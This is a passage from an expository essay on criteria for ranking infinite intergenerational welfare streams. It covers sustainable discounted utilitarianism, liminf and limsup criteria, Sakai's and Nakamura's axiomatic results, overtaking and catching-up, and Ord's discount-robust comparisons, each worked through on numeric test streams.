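Every member of the class satisfies both of Chichilnisky's non-dictatorship axioms. For Axiom 1, 0.7 for ever ranks above 0.6 for ever. If everything after the first K periods becomes 0 in the first stream and 1.0 in the second, the first is worth 0 and the second at least 0.6. The order reverses for every K, so the first K periods never determine the ranking alone. For Axiom 2, 0.6 for ever ranks above (0.3, 0.6, 0.6, ...) by restricted dominance, although the two streams differ only in the first period. However, the members are not sustainable preferences in Chichilnisky's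 full sense, because they fail the Pareto condition, which she also requires.

### Sustainable discounted utilitarianism on the test streams

Asheim and Mitra analysed the best-known member of the class in a 2010 article on models of economic growth. *Sustainable discounted utilitarianism* discounts as usual when today is no better off than the future, and otherwise lets the future's value decide:

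- V = (1−β)·u0 + β·V′ if u0 ≤ V′
- V = V′ if u0 > V′

With β = 0.97, V is the value of the future minus 3% of any amount by which today falls short of it. (The published versions first pass each generation's welfare through an increasing function. The examples here apply the formula to the utilities directly.)

Asheim (2016), in *Sustainable growth*, evaluates an endless stream by choosing a distant date T, valuing everything from T onwards by its discounted sum, and applying the formula backwards to the present. The stream's value is the limit of this result as T moves further into the future. The limit exists because a later T can lower the result but not raise it, and the result cannot fall below 0.

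For steady, the future is worth 0.6 and today is at 0.6, so the formula returns 0.6 at every step.

Under sacrifice, the stream from period 100 onwards has value 0.9. Welfare in period 99 is only 0.3, below that value, so the value one step back is 0.03 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.882. Another step back gives 0.865. Each step shrinks the gap between the value and 0.3 by 3%, so after 100 steps the value is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.97^100, or about 0.33.

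In the decline case, everything from period 100 onwards is worth 0.1. Period 99 is at 1.0, which is higher, so including it leaves the value at 0.1, and the value is still 0.1 when we work back to the present.

The table also includes a related criterion from the economist Guillermo Calvo (1978). It takes the discounted sum from each generation's date onwards and judges the stream by the lowest of these sums, or by the level they approach if there is no lowest.

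| Stream | Discounted sum | Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Calvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decline | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sacrifice | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Alternating | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mostly good | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Mostly bad | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Discounting ranks decline first because it counts the early plenty almost in full. A criterion that depends only on the tail ranks sacrifice first because it gives the early hardship no weight. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism counts early hardship but not early plenty, so it ranks steady first, sacrifice second and decline last. Chichilnisky's criterion produces this order only for a narrow range of θ.

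Decline is worth 0.1 at any β, even if the plenty lasted a million periods. Where sacrifice ranks depends on β and on how long the hardship lasts. It ranks above steady if the hardship lasts 22 periods or fewer, or if β is above about 0.993. In the forest example, every felling plan is worth 0 and keeping the forest is worth 0.25, at any β.

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism is stationary, but only by treating generations at different dates unequally. The opening (0.8, 0.2) is worth slightly more than (0.2, 0.8) when both are followed by 0.9 for ever. Rank-discounted utilitarianism instead discounts generations in order from worst off to best off. It gives all six test streams the same values as sustainable discounted utilitarianism does and treats those two openings as equally good, but it isn't stationary.

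The results in the last three rows are harder to accept. In each of those streams, every period at 0.2 moves the value 3% of the way towards 0.2, and no period at 1.0 raises it. Since the low periods recur forever, the value ends up at 0.2. The mostly good stream therefore ranks below the steady and sacrifice streams, although its low periods become ever rarer. Calvo's criterion avoids this, because a generation at 0.2 whose successors nearly all live at 1.0 has a high discounted sum of its own. However, Asheim notes that Calvo's criterion is not time consistent.

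### When a better-off present counts for nothing

Lauwers points out that sustainable discounted utilitarianism violates even the weakest Pareto condition, which requires a ranking to place a stream higher when every generation gains. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) ties with the stream that gives every generation 0. This is because each generation in the first stream is better off than all those after it, so no generation counts, and the tail approaches 0.

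The problem is most serious when ruin is unavoidable. Suppose welfare will be 0 from period 1,000 onwards whatever anyone does. The criterion assigns 0 both to a society that lives at 1.0 until then and to one that lives at 0.1. It therefore gives no reason to prefer the first, even though the second society's poverty would benefit nobody in the future.

One defence is that a planner chooses among feasible streams and seldom faces this comparison. Asheim finds that the criterion selects an efficient stream in each of the growth and resource models he examines. But in those models, unlike in the example above, society can avoid the decline.

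A planner could also break ties by the discounted sum, much as Lauwers suggests for other criteria that leave many streams tied. The combined ranking is stationary and satisfies the Pareto condition, although it cannot be represented by assigning each stream a single number. But the discounted sum matters only when streams are exactly tied. If the poorer society ended at 0.001 instead of 0, it would rank above the richer one, even though it spent a thousand generations at 0.1 instead of 1.0.

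Hammond Equity for the Future has a similar drawback when the future can be helped only a little. It justifies cutting the present generation's welfare from 1.0 to 0.102 to raise that of all later generations from 0.1 to 0.101. This may be defensible with infinitely many beneficiaries, but it is much less so with a few hundred.

### A poor present and a much richer future

The main objection to sustainable discounted utilitarianism is that it coincides with ordinary discounting on streams that never fall, so anyone who thinks discounting unfair to later generations will find it unfair too whenever the future is better off. Suppose everyone will have welfare 0.3 for ever unless the next 100 generations accept less, in which case all later generations will have 0.9. With β = 0.97, the criterion approves the sacrifice only if each of the 100 generations gives up at most about 0.03. If the sacrifice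 must last 200 generations, the limit falls to about 0.001, even though welfare would then triple permanently.

Defenders reply that this protects the worse-off. Asheim describes the intuition as a duty to help future generations if they are worse off than we are, but no unlimited duty to save for them if they turn out to be better off. He connects it to John Roemer's view that a generation may waive its own right to live as well as its successors, but may not waive theirs. Lauwers reports a related argument by Kenneth Arrow that if an investment yields benefits for ever, treating all generations alike would require the first one to give up nearly everything, which most people find unacceptable. Koopmans's "not a sin" defence also fits better here than it did for discounting in general, because this criterion gives no weight to the present's surplus when the future is worse off.

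The reply justifies giving a poor present some priority, but not this particular amount. When the future is at 0.9, the discount rate is 3% whether the present is at 0.3 or 0.85, although a generation at 0.85 hardly needs protecting. In the sacrifice stream, the hundredth generation is as poor as the first but has about a twentieth of its weight. Asheim also applies a strictly concave function to welfare, which already makes a gain to a rich generation count for less than the same gain to a poor one, so the further discount needs a separate justification.

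Other members of the class can tie the discount more closely to need. For example, one could subtract 5% of the *square* of today's shortfall, so that the deduction is almost zero for a shortfall of 0.05 and 0.018 for one of 0.6. Sacrifice would then be worth about 0.45, still less than steady but closer to it.

A planner who thinks the criterion requires too little saving for a richer future can also raise β. Under ordinary discounting, β determines both how much a poor present should save for a rich future and how much a rich present may take from a poor future. Under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, it determines only the first, because a future worse off than the present is never discounted.

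## Pessimistic and optimistic tail criteria: liminf and limsup

The mostly good stream has a liminf of 0.2, the lowest level to which it keeps returning, and a limsup of 1.0, the highest such level. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism also gives the stream a value of 0.2. Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, list asymptotic criteria like these among the positive results of a field that also has many impossibility theorems.

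The liminf is a cautious way to evaluate a tail that does not settle, because it measures lasting security. Welfare eventually stays above any level below the liminf, but it falls short of any level above the liminf infinitely often. The limsup measures what people can go on hoping for. Welfare exceeds any level below the limsup infinitely often, but it eventually stays below any level above the limsup.

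Two related measures also take the early periods into account. The *infimum*, or inf, is the lowest level anywhere in the stream, and the *supremum*, or sup, is the highest. If the stream has no lowest or highest level, the inf or sup is the level it approaches but never reaches.

| Stream | Inf | Liminf | Limsup | Sup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Decline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
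| Sacrifice | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternating | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mostly good | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mostly bad | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Lauwers calls the inf Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. The inf ranks steady above sacrifice, whereas the liminf ranks sacrifice higher because the hardship ends. The sup gives decline the top value of 1.0 because of its early plenty, but the limsup ranks it last.

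### Chambers's theorem

Chambers proved that a numerical criterion satisfies three axioms if and only if it is one of these four measures.

*Ordinal invariance* means that if we stretch or compress the welfare scale without changing the order of levels, the value of a stream changes in the same way as the levels do. For example, if we square every welfare level, the stream that alternates between 0.2 and 1.0 now alternates between 0.04 and 1.0. Its liminf changes from 0.2 to 0.04, which is 0.2 squared. The average is not ordinally invariant, because it changes from 0.6 to 0.52, while 0.6 squared is 0.36.

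*Weak monotonicity* means that a stream never loses value when some generations gain and none lose. If the low periods of the alternating stream rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the liminf rises to 0.5 and the limsup stays at 1.0, both of which weak monotonicity allows.

*Concatenation invariance* requires that if two streams have the same value, merging all their generations into one stream, in whatever order, preserves that value. Alcantud and García-Sanz (2009), in *A comment on "Intergenerational equity"*, call this reinforcement, a term from voting theory, where it means that two groups who reach the same verdict separately also reach it together. The condition rules out, for example, judging a stream by its second-worst-off generation. That rule values (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, ...) at 0.4, but merging the stream with a copy of itself gives two generations at 0.1, so the merged stream is worth only 0.1.

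Streams with two levels, 0.2 and 1.0, show why there is no fifth rule. Their value must be one of the two levels, because stretching the scale between them would change any intermediate value but not the stream. Merging makes the order and exact number of the periods irrelevant. For instance, if one bad period does not lower the value of a stream that is otherwise at 1.0, merging two such streams shows that two bad periods do not lower it either. The value can still depend on whether each level occurs finitely or infinitely often. By weak monotonicity, replacing good periods with bad ones cannot raise the value, so it can drop from 1.0 to 0.2 at only four places.

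| Rule | Finitely many bad periods | Infinitely many of both | Finitely many good periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inf | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Liminf | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Limsup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Weak monotonicity then extends each rule to streams with more than two levels, because we can bound any stream above and below by two-level streams.

Alcantud and García-Sanz show that adding one suitable axiom to the three is enough to single out each rule. In the two-level case, a single comparison can do this:

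- A planner who thinks that one bad generation makes an otherwise perfect future worse must use the inf.
- One who thinks that a single bad generation is better than bad generations that keep recurring must use the liminf.
- One who thinks that good generations that keep recurring are better than a single good one must use the limsup.
- One who thinks that one good generation improves an otherwise poor future must use the sup.

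Most people would agree with all four comparisons, but each rule satisfies only one of them and treats the other three pairs as ties. A rule that satisfies two or more must violate one of Chambers's axioms. Ordinal invariance is the natural one to drop if the sizes of gains and losses are meaningful, because it forbids using that information.

### Sakai's first theorem: only the tail counts

Toyotaka Sakai arrived at the liminf and limsup without assuming ordinal invariance. Sakai (2016), in *Limit representations of intergenerational equity*, begins with a complete ranking of bounded streams that satisfies four axioms:

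- finite anonymity;
- uniform Pareto: a stream is better if every generation gains at least some fixed amount, such as 0.01;
- weak non-substitution: a loss to the first generation, however large, does not make a stream worse if every later generation gains at least some fixed amount;
- sup continuity: if no period changes by more than a small amount, the stream's place in the ranking changes only a little.

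His first theorem states that a ranking satisfies all four if and only if a *generalised limit function* represents it. Such a function is continuous, assigns every convergent stream its limit, does not depend on any finite number of early periods, and increases whenever every generation from some date on gains at least a fixed amount.

Weak non-substitution is the most demanding of the four. Unlike Hammond Equity for the Future, it does not require the first generation to remain better off than the people it helps, so that generation can fall to 0 for a gain of 0.01 to everyone else. The discounted sum violates it. Sakai notes that his version is still weaker than others in the literature, since it allows the new stream to be only as good as the old one.

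The axiom mentions only one generation, but finite anonymity extends it to any finite number. Consider

y = (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and x = (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, ...).

The first two generations are much worse off in x, and all later ones are a little better off.

1. Starting from y, cut the first generation to 0.02 and raise everyone else by 0.02. By weak non-substitution, the result, (0.02, 0.92, 0.52, 0.52, ...), is at least as good as y.
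2. Swap the first two generations. By finite anonymity, (0.92, 0.02, 0.52, 0.52, ...) is just as good.
3. Cut the first generation to 0.02 again and raise everyone else by another 0.02. By weak non-substitution, (0.02, 0.04, 0.54, 0.54, ...) is at least as good as the stream in step 2.
4. Every generation in x is better off than in this last stream by at least 0.06. Uniform Pareto therefore ranks x above it, and so above y.

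If the opening lasts a million periods, the argument takes a million rounds. Each round raises the later generations' welfare by little enough that the total increase stays below their gain of 0.1. The proof also needs a welfare level lower than any in either opening, and one always exists because Sakai sets no fixed lower bound on welfare.

This establishes *tail Pareto*, the principle that one stream is better than another if, from some date on, every generation is better off in it by at least a fixed amount, whatever happens before then.

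With sup continuity, the opening then has no effect on the ranking. Suppose one stream gives 1.0 for 100 periods, another gives 0 for 100 periods, and both give 0.6 for ever after. If the first were strictly better, then by continuity it would remain better after we raised the second stream's tail by a small enough amount. But tail Pareto ranks the raised stream above the first, so the two original streams must be equally good.

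The theorem fixes the value of every convergent stream but leaves much more open for streams that don't converge. The liminf, the limsup and Banach limits are all generalised limit functions. Sakai notes that the existence of Banach limits depends on the axiom of choice.

### Sakai's second theorem: only two levels of the tail count

Sakai's second theorem replaces finite anonymity with strong anonymity. A ranking satisfies the new set of axioms if and only if it depends only on the liminf and limsup, through a continuous function that rises when both rise. The liminf alone, the limsup alone, and any weighted average of the two all qualify.

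A stream that repeats 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 forever illustrates the reasoning. Raising every 0.5 to 1.0 cannot make the stream worse, and lowering every 0.5 to 0.2 cannot make it better. Either change leaves infinitely many periods at 0.2, infinitely many at 1.0 and no others, so the result is a reordering of the stream that alternates between 0.2 and 1.0. By strong anonymity, both results are exactly as good as the alternating stream, so the original, which lies between them, must be as good too. The periods at 0.5 make no difference, and would make none even if they took up all but a vanishing share of the stream. Sakai proves the theorem for streams with finitely many levels, then uses these to approximate all other streams.

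Sakai also compares his result with one that Lauwers published in 1997. Like Sakai, Lauwers used strong anonymity and sup continuity, but he combined them with an axiom that links finite groups of generations to infinite ones and obtained rankings that depend on the inf and sup. No ranking belongs to both classes, because only Lauwers's rankings respond to the early periods.

Adding one more axiom, *pairwise Hammond*, leaves the liminf as the only criterion. The axiom requires a constant stream to be at least as good as any stream that alternates between a level below it and a level above it. For example, 0.21 forever must be at least as good as the stream that alternates between 0.2 and 1.0. The same holds for 0.201 and 0.2001, so by continuity the alternating stream can be worth no more than 0.2 forever. The opposite axiom, which favours alternation over any constant level below its peak,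 leads to the limsup by the same argument.

Under pairwise Hammond, half of all generations in this example give up 0.79 so that the other half can gain 0.01, even though the principle sounds like ordinary concern for the worse off.

### The mostly good and mostly bad streams tie

The alternating stream, the mostly good stream and the mostly bad stream have the same liminf and limsup, so every criterion in Sakai's second class ranks them as equally good.

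A small change turns the tie into a preference for the mostly bad stream. If every generation in the mostly good stream loses 0.01, nearly everyone in it lives at 0.99 and a few live at 0.19. By uniform Pareto, this new stream is worse than the original, so it is also worse than the stream the original tied with, in which nearly everyone lives at 0.2.

Used alone, the liminf ranks a constant 0.21 above the mostly good stream, even though more than half a million consecutive generations live at 1.0 between the bad periods at 524,288 and 1,048,576. The limsup alone ranks the mostly bad stream above a constant 0.99. By contrast, the long-run average, which *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) axiomatises, is 1.0 for the mostly good stream, 0.6 for the alternating one and 0.2 for the mostly bad one.

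### What the tie counts against

Giving up sup continuity, the most technical of Sakai's axioms, would not break this tie, because strong anonymity alone produces it. Asheim and Zuber (2013), in *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams*, define a ranking that compares the worst-off generations first, then the second worst-off, and so on. This ranking isn't sup continuous, and it still ties the two streams. One might still give up the axiom because, as Lauwers points out, it depends on how one measures the distance between two streams. With a suitable measure, every ranking is continuous and the axiom has no content.

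That leaves strong anonymity and the intuition that the mostly good stream is better. One argument against the intuition is that both streams have infinitely many generations at each level, so we can pair every good generation in one with a good generation in the other, and likewise for the bad ones. The streams differ only in when the good and bad generations live, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter morally if dates don't.

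In *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity*, Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2024) give another reason for strong anonymity. Policies can change how many people each generation contains, so there may be no natural way to match the people in one future with those in another. A ranking that depends on the matching would then be arbitrary. They also show that a utilitarian criterion with strong anonymity selects an efficient and sustainable path in Ramsey's model of saving. Their argument is strongest for lists of individual people. The test streams list periods, which come in the same order in both futures, and the share of good periods up to any date does not depend on any matching.

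A reordering of finitely many generations leaves the number at each level unchanged and alters only who lives at which level. An infinite reordering can do much more. Lauwers reproduces an example by Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel in which it makes every single generation better off. Halving their numbers to fit a scale from 0 to 1 gives

(1/2, 3/4, 1/6, 7/8, 1/10, 11/12, ...) and (3/4, 7/8, 1/2, 11/12, 1/6, 15/16, ...).

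The two streams contain the same levels in a different order. In the first stream, the levels at odd-numbered places fall towards 0 and those at even-numbered places rise towards 1. In the second, each even-numbered place takes the level that the next even-numbered place had in the first stream, and each odd-numbered place after the first takes the level that the previous odd-numbered place had. The first place takes the level that the second place had. Everyone is better off in the second stream, but strong anonymity implies that the two streams are equally good. Uniform Pareto avoids this conflict only because the gains shrink towards zero.

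The better argument for the intuition is that endless streams represent very long finite ones. At 25 years per period, 500 million years contain 20 million periods. If the mostly good stream ended there, 25 generations would have lived at 0.2 and the rest at 1.0. In the mostly bad stream, 25 would have lived at 1.0 and the rest at 0.2. Nobody who cares about later generations would be indifferent between these histories, and the gap between them widens as the horizon grows. The two streams tie only at infinity, where the idealisation no longer resembles the long finite streams it is meant to approximate. This counts against strong anonymity as a condition on generations in time.

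Weaker conditions can keep part of its appeal. *Fixed-step anonymity* allows reorderings within consecutive blocks of one fixed length, even if this moves infinitely many generations. It ties (0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 1.0, ...) with (1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2, ...) but not the mostly good stream with the mostly bad one. Lauwers reports that it is compatible with the Pareto condition, but not with Pareto and stationarity together. Sakai (2010), in *A characterization and an impossibility of finite length anonymity for infinite generations*, shows that even the somewhat broader condition of finite length anonymity conflicts with the requirement that a stream is better when every generation gains.

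Another option, *permutation invariance*, requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when both are reordered in the same way. Unlike strong anonymity, it is compatible with the full Pareto condition, and *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) uses both conditions to characterise a utilitarian ranking. But it does not allow the mostly good stream to rank higher either. Exchanging periods 1, 2, 4, 8, ... with all the others turns each stream into the other, so if mostly good ranked above mostly bad, it would also have to rank below it. The streams must therefore tie or go unranked, and a planner who wants to rank the mostly good stream higher has to reject permutation invariance for generations in time as well.

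Rejecting strong anonymity does not rule out the liminf, which still satisfies the axioms of Sakai's first theorem. An extremely cautious planner could adopt it, reasoning that no amount of prosperity makes up for disasters that never stop recurring. That is a reason to value the mostly good stream at 0.2, but it would have to hold no matter how rare the disasters became.

### No finite number of generations counts

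The other cost, a dictatorship of the future, remains even without strong anonymity because it already follows from Sakai's first theorem. Sakai notes that every generalised limit function, not only the liminf, violates Chichilnisky's condition against such a dictatorship.

Such a criterion also gives nobody a reason to act now. Suppose a society with welfare of 0.3 can raise it to 0.9 for ever, at any date and without any sacrifice. Moving today and moving after a million periods both lead to a tail at 0.9, so the criterion ranks them equally. Every later generation faces the same comparison. If they all delay, welfare stays at 0.3 for ever, which is the worst available outcome, even though the criterion ranks no single delay as worse than moving at once.

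The rankings in Sakai's second class are stationary because dropping a shared first period changes neither the liminf nor the limsup. They avoid the conflict between stationarity and equal treatment that Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra identified because they violate the condition that lowering the first generation's level makes a constant stream worse.

A ranking can satisfy strong anonymity and still give weight to early generations. Asheim and Zuber's ranking puts sacrifice below a constant 0.9 because it counts the hundred generations at 0.3. Rank-discounted utilitarianism also counts generations below the liminf, and both rankings violate weak non-substitution. But neither gives any weight to the hundred early generations at 1.0 in decline, because a ranking that works upwards from the worst off never reaches them when infinitely many generations live at 0.1.

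A planner can break ties by the discounted sum, as in sustainable discounted utilitarianism. With this tie-break, the society at 0.3 moves to 0.9 immediately, and the mostly good stream ranks above the mostly bad one, but the combined ranking is no longer anonymous or continuous. Lauwers takes the two-step idea from John Ferejohn and Talbot Page, who suggested in 1978 that broader principles of fairness could serve as side conditions on discounting.

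## Long-run averages, overtaking and the limits of equal treatment

The liminf and limsup depend on which levels keep recurring, however rarely, which is why they tie the mostly good stream with the mostly bad one. The *long-run average* also depends on how often each level occurs. It is the limit, as T grows, of the average welfare of the first T periods:

(u0 + u1 + ... + u(T−1)) / T.

| Stream | First 100 periods | First 1,000 | First million | Long-run average |
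|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Decline | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Sacrifice | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Alternating | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Mostly good | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Mostly bad | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

The 20 bad periods in the first million of the mostly good stream lower its average by only 0.000016, and the effect shrinks towards zero over time. The stream therefore ties with a constant stream of 1.0, although infinitely many generations live at 0.2. This result is easier to accept than that of the liminf, under which the whole stream has a value of 0.2.

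Nakamura notes that if a stream has a long-run average, its discounted sum approaches that average as β rises towards 1 and impatience disappears. Georg Frobenius proved this in 1880. At β = 0.97, the mostly good stream has a discounted sum of 0.89 and the mostly bad one 0.31. At β = 0.999, the sums are 0.99 and 0.21.

The steady and alternating streams have the same long-run average, so ranking by the average ignores fluctuation. A planner who dislikes fluctuation can apply a concave function to welfare before averaging. With square roots, for instance, the alternating stream becomes as good as a constant 0.52, while the mostly good stream keeps its value of 1.0. This penalises frequent lows without letting lows that become ever rarer determine the ranking.

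### Nakamura's axioms for averaging

Nakamura considers complete rankings of the streams that have a long-run average. Only the ranking by that average satisfies five axioms. Three of them are familiar: finite anonymity, continuity, and uniform Pareto, which ranks a stream higher if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. The other two are

- one-generation additivity: adding the same amount to the same generation's welfare in two streams does not change how they rank;
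- mean consistency: cut both streams off after T periods and fill each one's future with its own average so far. If the first filled stream is at least as good as the second for every large enough T, the first original stream is at least as good as the second.

Together, finite anonymity and one-generation additivity imply that any transfer between two generations leaves a stream equally good. Suppose the streams (0.5, 0.5, ...) and (0.1, 0.9, ...) are identical from the third generation on. Subtracting 0.4 from the second generation in both gives (0.5, 0.1, ...) and (0.1, 0.5, ...). These differ only by a swap of the first two generations, so they are equally good by finite anonymity. By additivity, the original streams are equally good too.

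The rest of the proof uses such transfers to compare whole streams. Take the alternating stream and a constant 0.5.

1. Cut both off after four periods and fill in the averages. This gives (0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, ...) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...).
2. Transfers turn the constant stream into (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, ...), which is equally good.
3. Every generation is now better off by 0.1 in the filled alternating stream, so uniform Pareto ranks it higher.
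4. The same steps work for every later cut-off, because the alternating stream's average stays above 0.5. By mean consistency, the full alternating stream is at least as good as 0.5 for ever. Repeating the argument with a constant 0.51 makes it strictly better.

The liminf violates mean consistency because it ranks a constant stream of 0.5 above the alternating stream. Nakamura concedes that using the average to date as a stand-in for the future is open to criticism, but points out that the axiom does not presuppose averaging. Judging a stream by its lowest or highest level also satisfies the axiom.

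Additivity is the more controversial axiom, because it implies that nothing is lost by moving 0.4 between two generations at 0.5, which leaves one at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off must either reject additivity or build that priority into the welfare numbers beforehand, as the square roots do.

### A stream whose average never settles

Some bounded streams have no long-run average. Suppose welfare is 1.0 for one period, 0.2 for the next two, 1.0 for the next four, 0.2 for the next eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. At the end of every 0.2 block, exactly a third of all periods so far have had welfare of 1.0, so the average is 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.47. At the end of the 1.0 blocks, that share approaches two thirds and the average approaches about 0.73.

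The average keeps moving between these two levels forever because each new block is as long as everything before it. The problem also arises with a finite horizon. If history ended after 16.8 million periods, its average would be 0.47, and if it ended after 33.6 million, the average would be 0.73.

Nakamura extends the averaging rule to all bounded streams by strengthening additivity, so that adding any third stream to both sides of a comparison never changes the ranking. A stream's value must then lie between the lowest and highest levels to which its running average keeps returning. The doubling-block stream can have any value from 0.47 to 0.73.

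Nakamura derives a second pair of bounds from axioms about repeating streams, by checking the running average only at every k-th date, and describes these bounds as more stringent. But for bounded streams, the two pairs are equal. Every date is fewer than k periods from a checked date, and adding or removing that few periods barely changes an average over a very long stretch.

Rules that satisfy these bounds and full additivity are *Banach limits*. A Banach limit is a linear rule that gives every bounded stream a tail value, which equals the ordinary limit where there is one and stays the same when the stream shifts in time. This value can differ from the long-run average. Suppose welfare is 1.0 except during disasters, when it is 0.2. The disasters begin at periods 2, 4, 8, 16, ... and last 1, 2, 3, 4, ... periods. The share of bad periods shrinks to zero, so the average is 1.0. But the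 disasters get longer without limit, so some Banach limits give the stream a value of 0.2, and Nakamura's axioms exclude those Banach limits.

Nakamura uses the axiom of choice to prove that fully additive rules exist, and leaves open whether the axiom is needed. A planner who gives up full additivity can use an explicit rule instead. One such rule values a stream at the lowest level to which its running average keeps returning, which is 0.47 for the doubling-block stream. Another uses the lowest level to which the discounted sum keeps returning as β approaches 1, which is about 0.598 for the same stream. The highest levels to which the running average and the discounted sum keep returning are 0.73 and 0.602, respectively.

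The difference arises because a running average stops at a single date, so its value depends heavily on whether a good or a bad block has just ended. The weights in a discounted sum decline gradually over several blocks, which nearly cancels the swings. For this stream, the choice between an optimistic and a pessimistic rule hardly matters if one approaches the long run through discounting.

### Overtaking and catching-up

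Gains to finitely many generations do not change a long-run average. Two older criteria, which economists developed in the 1960s, count such gains because they compare running totals.

- *Catching-up*: stream u is at least as good as stream v if, from some date on, u's running total is never below v's.
- *Overtaking*: u is better than v if, from some date on, u's total is always above v's. The two are equally good if, from some date on, their totals are always equal.

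Both satisfy the Pareto condition and finite anonymity, and both rank sacrifice above steady. Sacrifice falls behind steady by 30 over the first 100 periods, draws level after 200 and then stays ahead. Decline builds a lead of 40 over steady but loses it after 180 periods, so it ranks below steady.

Catching-up and overtaking treat the steady and alternating streams differently. The alternating stream's total is 0.4 behind the steady stream's after every odd-numbered period and level with it after every even-numbered one. The steady stream never trails, so catching-up ranks it higher. Overtaking doesn't rank the pair, because the steady stream is neither always ahead nor always level. A fixed-step version of catching-up allows us to check only the totals after every second period, and the streams then tie, as their averages do.

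That preference for steady is hard to defend, because it depends on the alternating stream starting with a low period. If the alternating stream started with 1.0, catching-up would rank it above steady. Lauwers discusses a similar pair and observes that preferring the stream whose good periods come first reveals a form of impatience, although catching-up contains no discount factor.

Neither criterion can rank the doubling-block stream against the steady stream, because the lead never stops changing. The doubling-block stream is ahead after 5 to 9 periods, behind after 11 to 19, ahead after 21 to 41, behind after 43 to 83, and so on. Both criteria do rank it above a constant stream of 0.4 and below a constant stream of 0.8, because those levels lie outside the range of its average.

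Comparing totals is only one way to extend a finite ranking to endless streams. Lauwers compares three streams that all settle at 0.5:

- x starts with 3,001 generations at 0.3;
- y starts with 2,000 generations at 0.2;
- z starts with 1,000 generations at 0.1 and 1,000 at 0.3.

The shortfalls from 0.5 add up to 600.2 for x and 600 each for y and z, so a utilitarian ranks y and z equal and x slightly lower. A planner who looks at the worst-off generation first prefers x to y and y to z. Both methods treat generations equally and satisfy the Pareto condition, so those two principles alone do not determine whether many small shortfalls are worse than fewer large ones.

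### Comparisons that hold at any discount rate

Disagreements about discounting can outweigh every other consideration in a long-run comparison. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion years of harm starting 500 years from now counts for less than one year of the same harm today. In *Robust longterm comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord looks for choices that people can agree on whatever discount rate they use.

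His main case is a risky technology. If it succeeds, it multiplies welfare at every future date by the same factor k. If it fails, humanity becomes extinct at once, which has a value of 0. Let V be the value of the future without the technology and p the probability of success. The expected value of using the technology is p × k × V, so it equals the value of abstaining when

p = 1/k.

V cancels out, so the result does not depend on the discount factor, the size of the population over time or the pattern of later extinction risks, provided that the technology changes none of these. A technology that doubles welfare for ever is worth an extinction risk of up to 50%, and one that makes it ten times better is worth up to 90%. Ord finds the second figure disconcerting. He replies that there may be safer ways to get the same benefits, in which case nobody should accept such a risk.

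The result also holds for criteria other than discounting, because multiplying a stream by k multiplies its liminf, limsup, long-run average and value under Chichilnisky's criterion by k. If steady welfare could rise from 0.6 to 0.9, a planner who maximises the expected value of any of these would accept a risk of up to one third. When welfare has an upper bound of 1, no technology can multiply a level of 0.6 by more than 1/0.6, so the acceptable risk from that level is at most 40%.

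The conditions are strict. None of steady, decline and sacrifice is a multiple of another, so their ranking still depends on how one weighs early against late periods. The timing of extinction matters too. Suppose the technology raises welfare from 0.6 to 0.9 now, but extinction, if it happens, comes after 100 periods. With β = 0.97, the discounted sum favours the technology by 0.86 to 0.60 even if extinction is certain. The long-run average still favours it only if the risk of extinction is below one third. Ord acknowledges that how long to delay a technology to make it safer also depends on discounting.

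The argument also requires a meaningful zero, the level of welfare at which existence has no value, because "twice as good" means nothing without one. Two people who agree about every gain and loss will accept different risks if they disagree about how far present welfare is above zero.

### No room on the number line

Overtaking and catching-up leave some pairs of streams unranked, and no formula could rank every pair without giving up some other property. Strong anonymity conflicts with the Pareto condition when one low period in the alternating stream rises to 1.0. The new stream is a reordering of the original, so strong anonymity ranks the two equally, while the Pareto condition ranks the new one higher.

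Finite anonymity avoids this conflict, because swapping finitely many generations cannot make up for the extra good period. But it leads to another conflict. According to Lauwers, Diamond's 1965 article contained a theorem, credited to Menahem Yaari, that no complete and continuous ranking satisfies both finite anonymity and the Pareto condition. Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, no rule that assigns each stream a number can satisfy both conditions.

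The proof needs only two welfare levels, 0.2 and 1.0. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and attach the first to period 0, the second to period 1, and so on. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let u(p) be the stream with welfare 1.0 in every period whose fraction is below p and 0.2 in every other period. Suppose that some rule W assigns each stream a number and satisfies both conditions.

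1. Raise the earliest bad period of u(p) to 1.0 and call the result u⁺(p). By the Pareto condition, W is higher for u⁺(p) than for u(p). This leaves a gap on the number line between the two values.
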